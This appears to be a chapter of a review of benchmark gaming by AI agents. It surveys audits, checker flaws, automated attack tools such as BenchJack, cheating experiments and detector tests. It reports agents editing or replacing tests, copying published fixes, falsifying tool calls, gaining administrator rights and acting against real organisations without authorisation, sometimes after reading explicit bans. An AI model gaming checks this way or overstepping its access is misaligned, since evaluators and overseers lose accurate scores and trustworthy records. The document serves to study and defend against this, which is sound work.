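In its technical report, OpenAI gives evidence that impossible tasks drove much of this. In OpenAI's internal tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The 22% is lower than the designers' estimate of the share of impossible tasks, perhaps because OpenAI's tests also accepted flags that agents had obtained through other flaws. Agents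 that could reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board.

Training contributed too. In one training task, an agent had to set a particular update time on a social media post, but the interface didn't allow this. The agent gained administrator rights, changed the time by another route and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

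Impossible tasks do not fully explain this behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate case that month in which agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Some of the prompts wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, but in other runs agents did this even though they had what they needed. AISI is adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. For ExploitGym, where some solutions are unknown, designers could at least let agents report that a task is impossible and give credit for correct reports.

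The incident also exposed a weakness in transcript review, which relies on an accurate record. METR found falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined. The falsifications it found were all small tests, but it could not rule out subtler changes. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors, which is hard to reconcile with METR's account of altered outputs in the transcripts it received. Whichever account is right, the harness should record tool calls somewhere the agent cannot reach.

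Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and METR's three investigators had only six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The model made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

### How much gaming is there?

These reviews establish that agents game tests without being told to, and that models from several developers do it. They do not establish how often it happens. The evaluators counted different things:

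| Evaluator | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | Reward hacking by o3 on HCAST | 0.7% of runs |
| CAISI, 2025 | Cheating that produced a pass, by several models on three benchmarks | 0.1–4.8% of runs |
| AISI, 2026 | Any attempt to cheat, by five models on cyber tasks | 7.8–14.1% of runs |

The models, tasks, detection methods and definitions in the table all differ, so it can't be read as a rise over time. Results for even a single model also depend on its instructions and harness. In preliminary tests after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its ordinary product instructions and harness could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

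Every figure also omits undetected cases, because human review of the flagged runs only removes false alarms. If a detector catches a fraction *s* of the gaming, the reported rate is *s* times the true one. GPT-5.4's reported rate is 14.1%, but its true rate would be about 18% if AISI's monitor caught four cases in five, and about 28% if it caught half. Evaluators can estimate *s* by testing a detector on known cases, but it may be lower for kinds of gaming nobody has seen yet.

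Finding no cases at all is weak evidence unless the sample is large. If gaming occurs in a fraction *r* of runs, the chance that a reviewer finds none in *n* randomly chosen transcripts is

(1 − *rs*)ⁿ.

Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a rate of 5% takes about 75 clean transcripts if human readers catch 80% of cases, or about 120 if an automated reader catches half. In both scenarios, the chance of finding no cases would be just under 5% if the true rate were 5%. To rule out a rate of 0.2%, the figure for grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified, the same automated reader would need about 3,000 clean transcripts.

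A falling rate is also ambiguous. METR warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It suggests fixing the scoring function instead. Transcripts reveal a loophole only after an agent has tried it, so serious faults in a checker can go undiscovered. Transcripts are even less help with memorised tool behaviour, which breaks no rule and, like the habitual retry in Dana's shop, may leave no trace.

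## Audits of the checkers that decide whether a task was done

An auditor can read the scoring code to find loopholes before any agent tries them, checking whether the code would pass a run that didn't complete the task or fail one that did.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) turned these questions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. The checklist covers two main conditions. Task validity means an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task should test. Outcome validity means the checker passes a run if and only if the agent did the task. Other items cover what designers should report when they cannot remove a fault.

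Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary of the project for a general audience, reports severe problems in eight of the ten.

The clearest case is τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. An agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of its airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The designers had included requests that the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these requests, the correct final database is identical to the starting one, so an agent that does nothing passes. They made up 38% of the airline tasks but only 6% of the retail tasks.

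An agent that refuses a request for the right reason deserves to pass these tasks, since an agent that tries to help can fail them by granting the request. The result therefore doesn't mean that 38 points of every airline score were unearned.

Other benchmarks accepted evidence that only resembled success. WebArena, a test of web browsing, used a language model as a judge, which accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the length of a 63-minute journey. CVE-Bench searched a database's log for a command that makes the database pause but didn't check that the command had run, which overstated agents' success rate by 32.5 percentage points. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. Agents couldn't read the tests without the password, but they could replace them and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

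Faults can also lower scores. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a desktop computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. By the time of the audit, changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 points.

### BenchJack, an automated attacker

Someone has to work through a checklist again for every new benchmark and every revision. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automated the work with BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. They first reviewed known cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes:

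| Class of flaw | Design fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the checker share files or a running process | Run the checker outside the agent's environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | Keep solutions off the agent's machine |
| Code execution in the checker | The checker runs the agent's text as a program | Treat the agent's output only as data |
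| Injected instructions | A model acting as judge can take the agent's answer for an instruction | Mark off the answer clearly and cross-check the verdict with fixed rules |
| Weak text matching | A short expected answer can turn up by chance in a long reply | Require a near-exact match for short answers |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The checker tests something easier than the task, or doesn't count a scoring error as a failure | Put every task through the full scoring process |
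| Trust in untrusted output | The checker relies on a result that the agent could have altered | Produce the result where the agent cannot write |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task needs | Grant only the access the task needs |

An audit has three stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** BenchJack installs the benchmark, finds the scoring code and the task files, and maps every point at which something the agent controls reaches the checker.
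2. **Flaw scan.** It searches for each of the eight classes and records where each flaw is, how serious it is and which tasks it affects. Standard code scanners catch the simpler patterns, but errors of logic need closer reading.
3. **Exploit construction.** It builds an attack that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The attack has to run the benchmark in the official way, using only information and actions available to a model under test.

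The third stage matters because a suspected flaw may be harmless, whereas anyone can check a score. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, and its attacks achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, a collection of very different tasks, the attack worked on all the tasks in one part. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task is enough to make the whole score meaningless.

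These results measure how far an agent could game the benchmarks, not how often agents do. BenchJack could pass nearly every task in SWE-bench Verified, but CAISI found grader gaming in only 0.2% of the ordinary runs it searched. BenchJack was given the scoring code and told to break it. An agent working on a software repair may never look for the flaw, although training a model to maximise its score on the same benchmark would reward it for finding one.

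### Misplaced trust in SWE-bench

SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug report and a copy of the program's code. The agent submits a patch (a set of code changes). The harness applies the patch inside a container (an isolated software environment), runs the project's tests there and reads the results.

Before it runs the tests, the harness restores the test files that belong to the original fix but leaves any other files the agent has added. These can include settings files that the testing program loads automatically when it starts, and those settings can change the results it reports. The agent's patch can therefore alter the results the harness uses to decide whether the task was done. In Dana's shop, this would be like letting the agent edit the software that looks up orders, then using that software to check whether order 1187 had been cancelled.

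Wang and colleagues used a second coding agent to patch each flaw that BenchJack had exploited, then ran BenchJack on the repaired benchmarks. After one round, almost all the original attacks failed, but new ones often succeeded. The repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Three rounds brought the share below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, though a better attacker than BenchJack might still find flaws in those two.

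SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained easy to game. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the original designs. If the agent and the checker run in the same place, each repair blocks one way for the agent to interfere with the checker but leaves the others.

### Running the checker out of reach

A more reliable fix is to take evidence from a place the agent cannot write to. The shop's checker could open its own connection to the database once the agent's access has ended. Coding tasks are harder to protect this way because the tests have to run the agent's code.

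*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes one solution. The earlier harness ran the tests in the environment the agent had just used. The new one saves the agent's patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the original environment and runs the tests there. This discards any changes outside the patch, such as a replaced Python interpreter or an altered software library. But the patch itself can contain tampering, so the harness also has to undo changes to test files before it runs the hidden tests.

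Agents must also be isolated from published answers. Before the revision, a leading model had copied published fixes word for word from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of them. Shao and colleagues proposed measuring a shortcut's effect by subtracting the score without it from the score with it. By that measure, copying added about 32 points on those tasks. Some of the drop could be due to chance, since the model had passed all 351 tasks the first time and could only do worse when it repeated them. But Dan and colleagues also cite a separate repair of the same benchmark, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes.

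The 237 passes also show that copying a solution is poor evidence that the model couldn't solve the task itself. It could solve about two thirds of those tasks without the published fix, so a reviewer who failed every run that involved copying would understate what the model can do.

### What blocking the web costs

Poolside, a company that trains coding models, had the same problem during training. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that one model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, with no such rise on other benchmarks. The copies of the code supplied with the tasks still contained a history of later changes, including the fixes. Poolside removed that history, but agents then looked for the fixes on GitHub.

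Blocking GitHub had drawbacks, because the software that sets up the agent and the software that runs the tests both downloaded components from there. Agents also had good reasons to visit the site, such as reading the source code of a library that the program uses. The block left other sources available, and agents went on to search web archives and collections of published software packages.

Blocking the whole web would stop this, but some benchmarks need web access. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to work from an online video. Employers would also want a coding agent to search for background information, so a test without the web measures a narrower skill.

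Even people can find it hard to say what counts as cheating. In another Terminal-Bench task, an agent searched for problems similar to its own and found a small graphics program on its author's website. The agent took ideas from the program but did not copy it directly. Adams and colleagues point out that relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill.

They conclude that changing a benchmark cannot remove this kind of gaming while agents have network access. They added an instruction not to use task-specific solutions or hints, which reduced the cheating but did not end it. The instruction also makes it fair to penalise a model that cheats anyway. They are combining it with automated judges and regular reading of transcripts.

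Dan and colleagues avoid part of the drawback by setting network access separately for each phase of a run. While the agent works, its environment can connect only to the model that drives it. The checker can still download a missing component later. This solves the installation problem, but the score now measures how the agent performs without the web. That matters less for a bug caused by the supplied code than for a task that requires research.

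### Comparing the whole state

Tests of office tasks can avoid many of these difficulties, because the result is a set of records and the checker can compare all of them. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) contains 224 tasks built around copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The harness saves every table in the database before the agent starts and again when it finishes, then lists every record the agent added, deleted or changed.

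Each task comes with a set of required changes, and a short list of fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. A run passes only if

P = clean × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

equals 1. Each a is 1 if the agent made one of the required changes, and "clean" is 1 if every change is either required or on the ignore list. One unexplained change brings the result to zero. Agent-Diff also gives partial credit, but an agent that makes eight of ten required changes and deletes an unrelated file gets nothing.

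Dana's request could be checked in three ways. A text match looks for the word "cancelled" in the agent's last message. A final-state check tests whether order 1187 is cancelled and order 1182 is unchanged. A full comparison covers every record in the shop.

| What the agent did | Correct verdict | Text match | Final-state check | Full comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled 1187 and said it was "cancelled" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
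| Cancelled 1187 and said it was "called off" | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Said "cancelled" but cancelled nothing | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Cancelled 1187 and another customer's order, and said "cancelled" | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Cancelled 1187 without asking Dana, and said "cancelled" | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Only the full comparison catches the damage to the other customer. None of the three catches the missing confirmation.

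The full comparison also takes more work to set up. For example, cancelling an order creates a refund, so the designer has to list the refund among the required changes, or every correct run will fail. Pysklo and colleagues reviewed the required changes and the ignored fields by hand for each task. Zhu and colleagues say that the checker has to accept every acceptable outcome when a task has more than one. The comparison also assumes that the simulated tools change what they report changing, and that assumption needs a separate audit.

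Pysklo and colleagues also found signs of memorised tool behaviour, which a comparison of records cannot detect. Box added a group of functions called Hub in July 2025, too late for most of the nine models to have seen it in training. Without documentation, the models averaged 54.1 points on Hub tasks and 73.1 on other Box tasks. Documentation raised the Hub scores by 19 points and the others by about 3. The models apparently knew the older functions already, so high scores on those are weaker evidence that they can learn a tool from its description.

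### Correct work that fails

Every added requirement is another chance to reject a good solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

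- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests demanded one particular way of writing the solution. In one case they called a new function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a working repair with a different name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour the description had not requested. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

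The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, which are more likely to have unfair tests. If all the other tasks are sound, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, have faulty tests. The audit would also tend to miss tests that are too lenient, because o3 would be more likely to pass them, which would keep those tasks out of the audit.

Over-strict tests can reward memorisation, which strict checking should prevent. A model that has memorised the original fix can supply a name that the tests require but the description omits, while a model working only from the description fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an option that the description did not call for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that option.

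OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are also broken. Some tests rejected valid work, and others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete repairs could pass. Human reviewers judged weak coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review led by AI agents.

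Dan and colleagues then repaired 391 of the tasks and dropped 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the work. Their rule was that the instruction must state every behaviour the hidden tests check, but not how the original fix achieves it. In 119 tasks, the main repair was to add a missing requirement. In another 18, the engineers had to cut back an instruction that gave away too much of the solution or the tests. To check a revised instruction, they gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, and kept the revision only if that person's work passed.

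### Testing a checker from both sides

Let *a* be the share of correct runs that a checker rejects and *b* the share of wrong runs that it accepts. An agent that truly succeeds on a fraction *p* of tasks has an expected score of

S = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

Suppose a checker wrongly fails 20% of solved tasks (*a* = 0.2) and wrongly passes 30% of unsolved ones (*b* = 0.3). An agent that truly solves 60% of tasks scores 60%, because the two errors happen to cancel. Agents that solve 90% and 30% score 75% and 45%, so the checker halves the gap between them. Researchers cannot correct the scores with fixed values of *a* and *b*, because *b* is higher for an agent that looks for loopholes.

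Two easy trials catch the worst cases. A designer runs a reference solution, which should pass every task, and a do-nothing agent, which should fail every task. If the reference solution fails, the checker is too strict or the environment is broken. If the do-nothing agent passes, an agent can pass the task without doing any work. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, the reference solutions pass all 642 tasks and an empty patch fails all of them.

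It is sometimes acceptable for the do-nothing agent to pass a task. Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGameEval*, tested agents on building and repairing video games in Roblox's editor. After running the do-nothing agent and reading the checks that no model had passed, they dropped four of the 117 tasks. The do-nothing agent still passed five of the remaining 113. The researchers kept those five because the tasks test whether an agent preserves features that already work, and some models do break them. A benchmark with such tasks should publish the do-nothing score beside the others, so that readers know the baseline.

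The two trials test nothing between a perfect solution and no solution. To find wrong patches that fall in between, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model write patches designed to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each patch that passed and the reference fix on the same range of inputs, and counted the task as exploitable if the two behaved differently.

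Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the attacker, exploited 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%). The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 exploited 57.8% on average. Both attackers saw the tests and the beginning of the reference fix. When Rajan hid the fix from Sonnet 5.5, its rate was 32%. These rates include harmless differences. If only differences on inputs described in the bug report are counted, the rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 when it saw the beginning of the fix.

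The comparison with the reference fix was necessary. Sonnet 4 had classified three further tasks as exploitable, but the only patches that passed were the real fix. When Sonnet 5.5 worked without access to the fix, 31% of its successful "exploits" were the correct solution.

Rajan also attacked the repaired SWE-Bench Pro and found incorrect patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One patch implemented a security option that blocked only the two inputs used in the tests. Yet Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the full set, so hardly any of the tests can still be rejecting that model's correct work. The repairs fixed over-strict tests much more thoroughly than lenient ones, partly because the engineers dropped tasks with weak tests instead of writing better tests, which removed only the weaknesses they had noticed.

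Writing better tests is error-prone. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block the wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference fix. A second model judged whether the new tests worked, but only 31 of the 61 favourable verdicts that could be checked by running the code were correct. Rajan therefore counts a repair only if the reference fix passes the new test and the wrong patch fails it. By that standard, all 23 exploitable SWE-Bench Pro tasks now have a working repair.

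## Experiments that give agents a chance to cheat, and tests of cheating detectors

In an ordinary benchmark run, a reviewer who finds a suspicious step has to work out whether it was cheating and whether the agent would have passed without it. Both questions are easier to answer when experimenters build the opportunity to cheat into the task. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the instructions or the agent's access to the tests, and see how often agents still cheat. If the design makes every cheat identifiable, the same runs can also test a cheating detector.

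### Tests that an honest agent fails

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) rewrites the tests of coding tasks so that they contradict the instructions. In Dana's shop, the equivalent would be a checker that passes the agent only if it cancels order 1182, the lamp she wants to keep. An agent that does what Dana asks will fail, so the share of runs that pass is the cheating rate.

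The tasks come from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming-contest problems. The experiment has three stages:

1. **Rewriting the tests.** Claude Sonnet 4 produces two versions of each task. The one-off version changes a single expected answer: if a function should return 4, the test demands 5. The conflicting version keeps the correct test and adds the wrong one, so the function would have to return both 4 and 5 for the same input.
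2. **Checking the new tests.** For SWE-bench, the researchers run the original fix and an empty patch against the new tests. If either passes, they drop the task. This removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so its tasks did not get this check.
3. **Running the agent.** The agent can read and edit the tests. It can submit up to ten times and sees which tests failed. Its instructions are to leave the tests alone and, if they contradict the task, to stop and explain why.

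On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. Models cheated far less on the short problems, where GPT-5's rate on the one-off version was 2.9%. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, despite the instruction. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including writing code that treated the test inputs as special cases. Write-protecting the tests stops models from editing them but doesn't stop them from writing special cases for the test inputs.

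Zhong and colleagues tried several countermeasures:

| Change | Effect on cheating | Effect on honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Falls to almost zero | Lower scores on the original tasks |
| Make the tests read-only | Falls, especially for Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests | Scores recover |
| Let the agent stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 falls from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, Opus 4.1 much less | Slightly lower scores |
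| Use stricter instructions (conflicting LiveCodeBench) | GPT-5 falls from 92% to 1%, o3 from over 85% to 33% | No significant change |
| Allow one submission instead of several | Average falls from 38% to 33% | Pass rate falls from 83% to 80% |

The instructions had a much smaller effect on longer tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the strict wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

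GPT-5's 76% rate comes from tasks that could not be passed honestly. Most real tasks can be, so the rate is not an estimate of how many of its ordinary SWE-bench passes come from cheating. The situation is still realistic, because OpenAI's audit found many SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests require something the description omits.

Some of these passes are also weaker evidence of cheating than others. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) point out in *EVILGENIE* that a programmer who finds a wrong test should arguably correct it, and that doing so is a violation only because of the explicit instruction. That defence doesn't cover an agent that notices the contradiction and writes code to satisfy the wrong test anyway.

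### Shortcuts beside an honest solution

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) studies the more common situation in which the agent could do the work but a shortcut is available. The tasks involve processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged records, with six steps in each family of tasks. BenchJack was told to break the scoring code, but Thaman's prompt doesn't mention scoring or cheating. A grader outside the agent's environment recomputes the answers, and fixed rules separately search the log for exploits, so a run can be both correct and dishonest.

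In one task, the agent had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. The grader's index of the answers was in a nearby folder. o3 found the index and copied the answers in two tool calls, whereas an honest solution takes about eight. When Thaman removed the folder, o3 solved the task honestly.

Across 13 models, the exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit by varying intermediate results, verifying each step, protecting the scoring and limiting file access. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the changes did not make the honest work noticeably harder.

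A low exploit rate on easy tasks did not guarantee a low rate on harder ones. Thaman made harder variants with more data, tighter limits and the same shortcuts. The typical successful honest run took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 0% to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. When Thaman linked steps into longer chains, exploits became much more common at the fifth step, the first where agents could not check their own work.

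Some of the detailed figures are hard to reconcile with the reported sample sizes. Thaman lists ten instances per family for each model, or 60 scored steps, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%. Including all the chained runs would lower that to about 1%, but some single-family rates are as low as 0.3%. The large differences between models are more trustworthy than the small ones.

### The effect of reasoning training

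R1-Zero, the model with the highest rate in Thaman's study, learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training but learned afterwards mainly from examples, had a rate of 0.6%. The 95% confidence intervals are far apart, at 0.1–2.6% for V3 and 10.0–18.5% for R1-Zero. But the two models differ in all their later training, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the gap.

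*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of models before and after reasoning training in eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a customer-service agent must send every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers measure whether it withholds the link more often from angry customers. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In a third, the agent is told to summarise an article, but the file is empty, and the agent can report the problem or invent a summary.

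Gaming increased in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. For example, if a model gamed 10% of its runs before training, a 32% increase would raise that to 13.2%, and a 170% increase would raise it to 27%. The smallest increase was in the OLMo pair, where the earlier model had already trained on written reasoning from two other reasoning models. The next smallest was 56%, from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1.

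That 56% increase is much smaller than the 23-fold difference Thaman found between V3 and R1-Zero. R1 and R1-Zero are different models, and the tasks differ too, so the two studies agree on the direction of the effect but provide little evidence of its size. Some of the increase may also reflect greater ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models struggled to make progress in some of the more complicated settings, which made gaming impossible. The increase was much larger in coding settings (301% on average) than elsewhere (43%), possibly because developers do so much of this training on code.

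Longer reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest gaming rates with reasoning switched off.

The researchers also tried telling agents not to use the particular exploit available in each setting. This lowered the cheating rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low, but designers can only warn against exploits they know about. Letting agents give up on impossible tasks reduced cheating by OpenAI's and xAI's models. For the other models, it had no effect or slightly increased cheating, much as Zhong and colleagues found with Opus 4.1.

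### The Dreadnode trial

The largest test of instructions comes from the security company Dreadnode. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models from seven developers the same 23 medium-difficulty hacking puzzles from Cybench. Each agent had a shell, Python and web search, and could work for 30 minutes or 1,000 steps. Each model attempted each puzzle once under each of three prompts:

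- The baseline prompt had no instruction about cheating.
- The standard prompt required a legitimate solution. It ruled out searching the web for the answer or reading it from the evaluation's own files.
- The severe prompt added that the evaluation was monitored, listed the forbidden actions, and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure, even with a correct answer.

This produced 1,518 transcripts. Kouremetis and colleagues audited all of them but excluded 23 from the results because, under the standard prompt, Grok 4.20 mostly stopped without attempting the puzzles.

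Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript first. A program then searched for patterns that suggested cheating, such as a competition's name in a web search. The researchers added this step because Sonnet missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. Sonnet reconsidered the cases where it and the program disagreed, and a person settled the rest. Searching for a general hacking technique did not count as cheating.

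| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Runs with any attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 (37.1%) | 30 (14.7%) | 11 (5.9%) |
| Runs passed without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Runs with a web search for the solution | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Runs that probed the evaluation's files | 15 | 29 | 20 |

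Under the baseline prompt, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The severe prompt cut the rate of cheating attempts by about three quarters, but eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating. In seven runs, a model mentioned the ban in its reasoning and then broke it.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the prompts may have redirected some cheating from the web to the evaluation's files. The evidence for this is weak, because a rise from 15 runs to 20 could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger that the severe prompt greatly reduced web searches but did not noticeably reduce the probing of files, so designers still need to prevent agents from accessing those files.

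The researchers also say some scores were inflated up to fivefold. That figure overstates how much the models depended on cheating because, as with the copied fixes on SWE-Bench Pro, they could often have solved the tasks themselves. GPT-5.4 passed 10 puzzles under the baseline prompt, only 2 of them cleanly, but 9 of its 11 passes under the standard prompt were clean. Claude Opus 4.8 had 8 clean passes and 11 cheated ones under the baseline prompt, and 20 clean passes and no cheated ones under the standard prompt.

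A fairer estimate compares the original pass rate with the clean pass rate after agents are told not to cheat. For the same models, the difference is about 6 points with the standard prompt and 7 with the severe one, less than half the 15-point gap within the baseline runs. This estimate assumes that the audit caught cheating equally well under all three prompts. If the warnings led some agents to hide their cheating better, the passes counted as clean under those prompts may include cheating that the audit missed.

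Comparisons between individual models are less reliable, because each model attempted each puzzle only once per prompt. Even when a model cheated under neither of two prompts, its result on a puzzle differed between them 18.9% of the time. Kouremetis and colleagues therefore advise against drawing conclusions from differences of four puzzles or fewer. They found no consistent relationship between ability and cheating.

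### Why earlier audits found less

CAISI had found that agents passed by cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench runs. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite Meerkat, an April 2026 study by Stein, Brown and colleagues that searched transcripts from several benchmarks. It found cheating by four models in 16 of 464 successful Cybench transcripts (3.4%).

CAISI's figure is a share of all runs, while Meerkat's is a share of passes. The cheating rate in Dreadnode's baseline runs was higher on both measures. Agents passed by cheating in 15.4% of all runs, about 50 times CAISI's rate, and 37.1% of passes involved cheating, about 11 times Meerkat's rate.

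Dreadnode's definition explains part of the difference. Dreadnode counted any search that named the puzzle or the competition, even if the agent found no solution, while Meerkat counted confirmed cases. Dreadnode also counted failed attempts, but these do not affect either of the matched comparisons. The UK institute counted failed attempts too and found at most 14.1%, so counting them does not necessarily produce such high rates.

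The conditions also differed. Dreadnode gave its agents a ready-made web search tool, whereas the agents in CAISI's runs searched the internet through their coding tools. Dreadnode's baseline prompt did not forbid looking up solutions, and Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that default instructions may have suppressed cheating in other evaluations. Their own results support this, since cheating accounted for 5.9% of passes with the severe prompt, not far above Meerkat's 3.4%. The earlier figures may therefore have been roughly right for the runs they described, but not for agents that have easy web search and no rule against looking up solutions.

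### How well the detectors work

Gabor and colleagues compared three types of detector on 154 difficult LiveCodeBench problems. Each agent worked in a folder containing the tests and the program that ran them, and could edit both. The researchers withheld 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent. Nine problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the description.

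**Held-out tests.** A solution written just to pass the visible tests should fail the hidden ones. Three commercial coding agents produced 14 submissions that passed only the visible tests. Seven were reward hacks, three were rough solutions that worked on many inputs but not in general, and four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. The researchers' tables show 14 reward hacks in total, so this method caught half. Of the seven it missed, four passed every test and three failed even the visible ones.

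**File-edit checks** flag any change to the test files. Only Google's Gemini CLI triggered them, in six cases. In five, it had deleted the test program after passing, apparently to tidy up. In the other, it had edited the program, but its solution was correct anyway. The checks uncovered no undeserved passes in these runs. They would be more useful in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, where the Claude models cheated mainly by editing tests.

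A model judge is a language model that reads the problem and the final solution, then classifies the solution as a reward hack, a rough solution or a legitimate attempt. On the clear problems, GPT-5 caught every known reward hack and raised one false alarm. On the ambiguous problems, it missed two hacks and raised two false alarms. Gabor and colleagues conclude that model judges are highly effective in clear cases.

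That conclusion is based on very little data. The researchers report 12 confirmed reward hacks among the 308 submissions they used to test the judges, but their tables add up to 11, of which only four were on clear problems. If a detector catches four cases out of four, the 95% confidence interval for its true hit rate runs from 40% to 100%. The researchers also reviewed mainly the submissions that at least one detector had flagged, so a hack that every detector missed would probably not be counted.

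*ImpossibleBench* provides a much larger test, because every pass on an impossible task is a known cheat. As judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86–89% of the cheats on the short LiveCodeBench problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught only 42–50% and Opus 4 57–65%. One missed cheat was on a task to replace two outdated settings in a program. The altered test required an outdated setting to take priority over its replacement. Claude Opus 4.1 first wrote the correct code, then reversed it after the test failed, explaining that this preserved compatibility with older programs. Opus 4 accepted the explanation.

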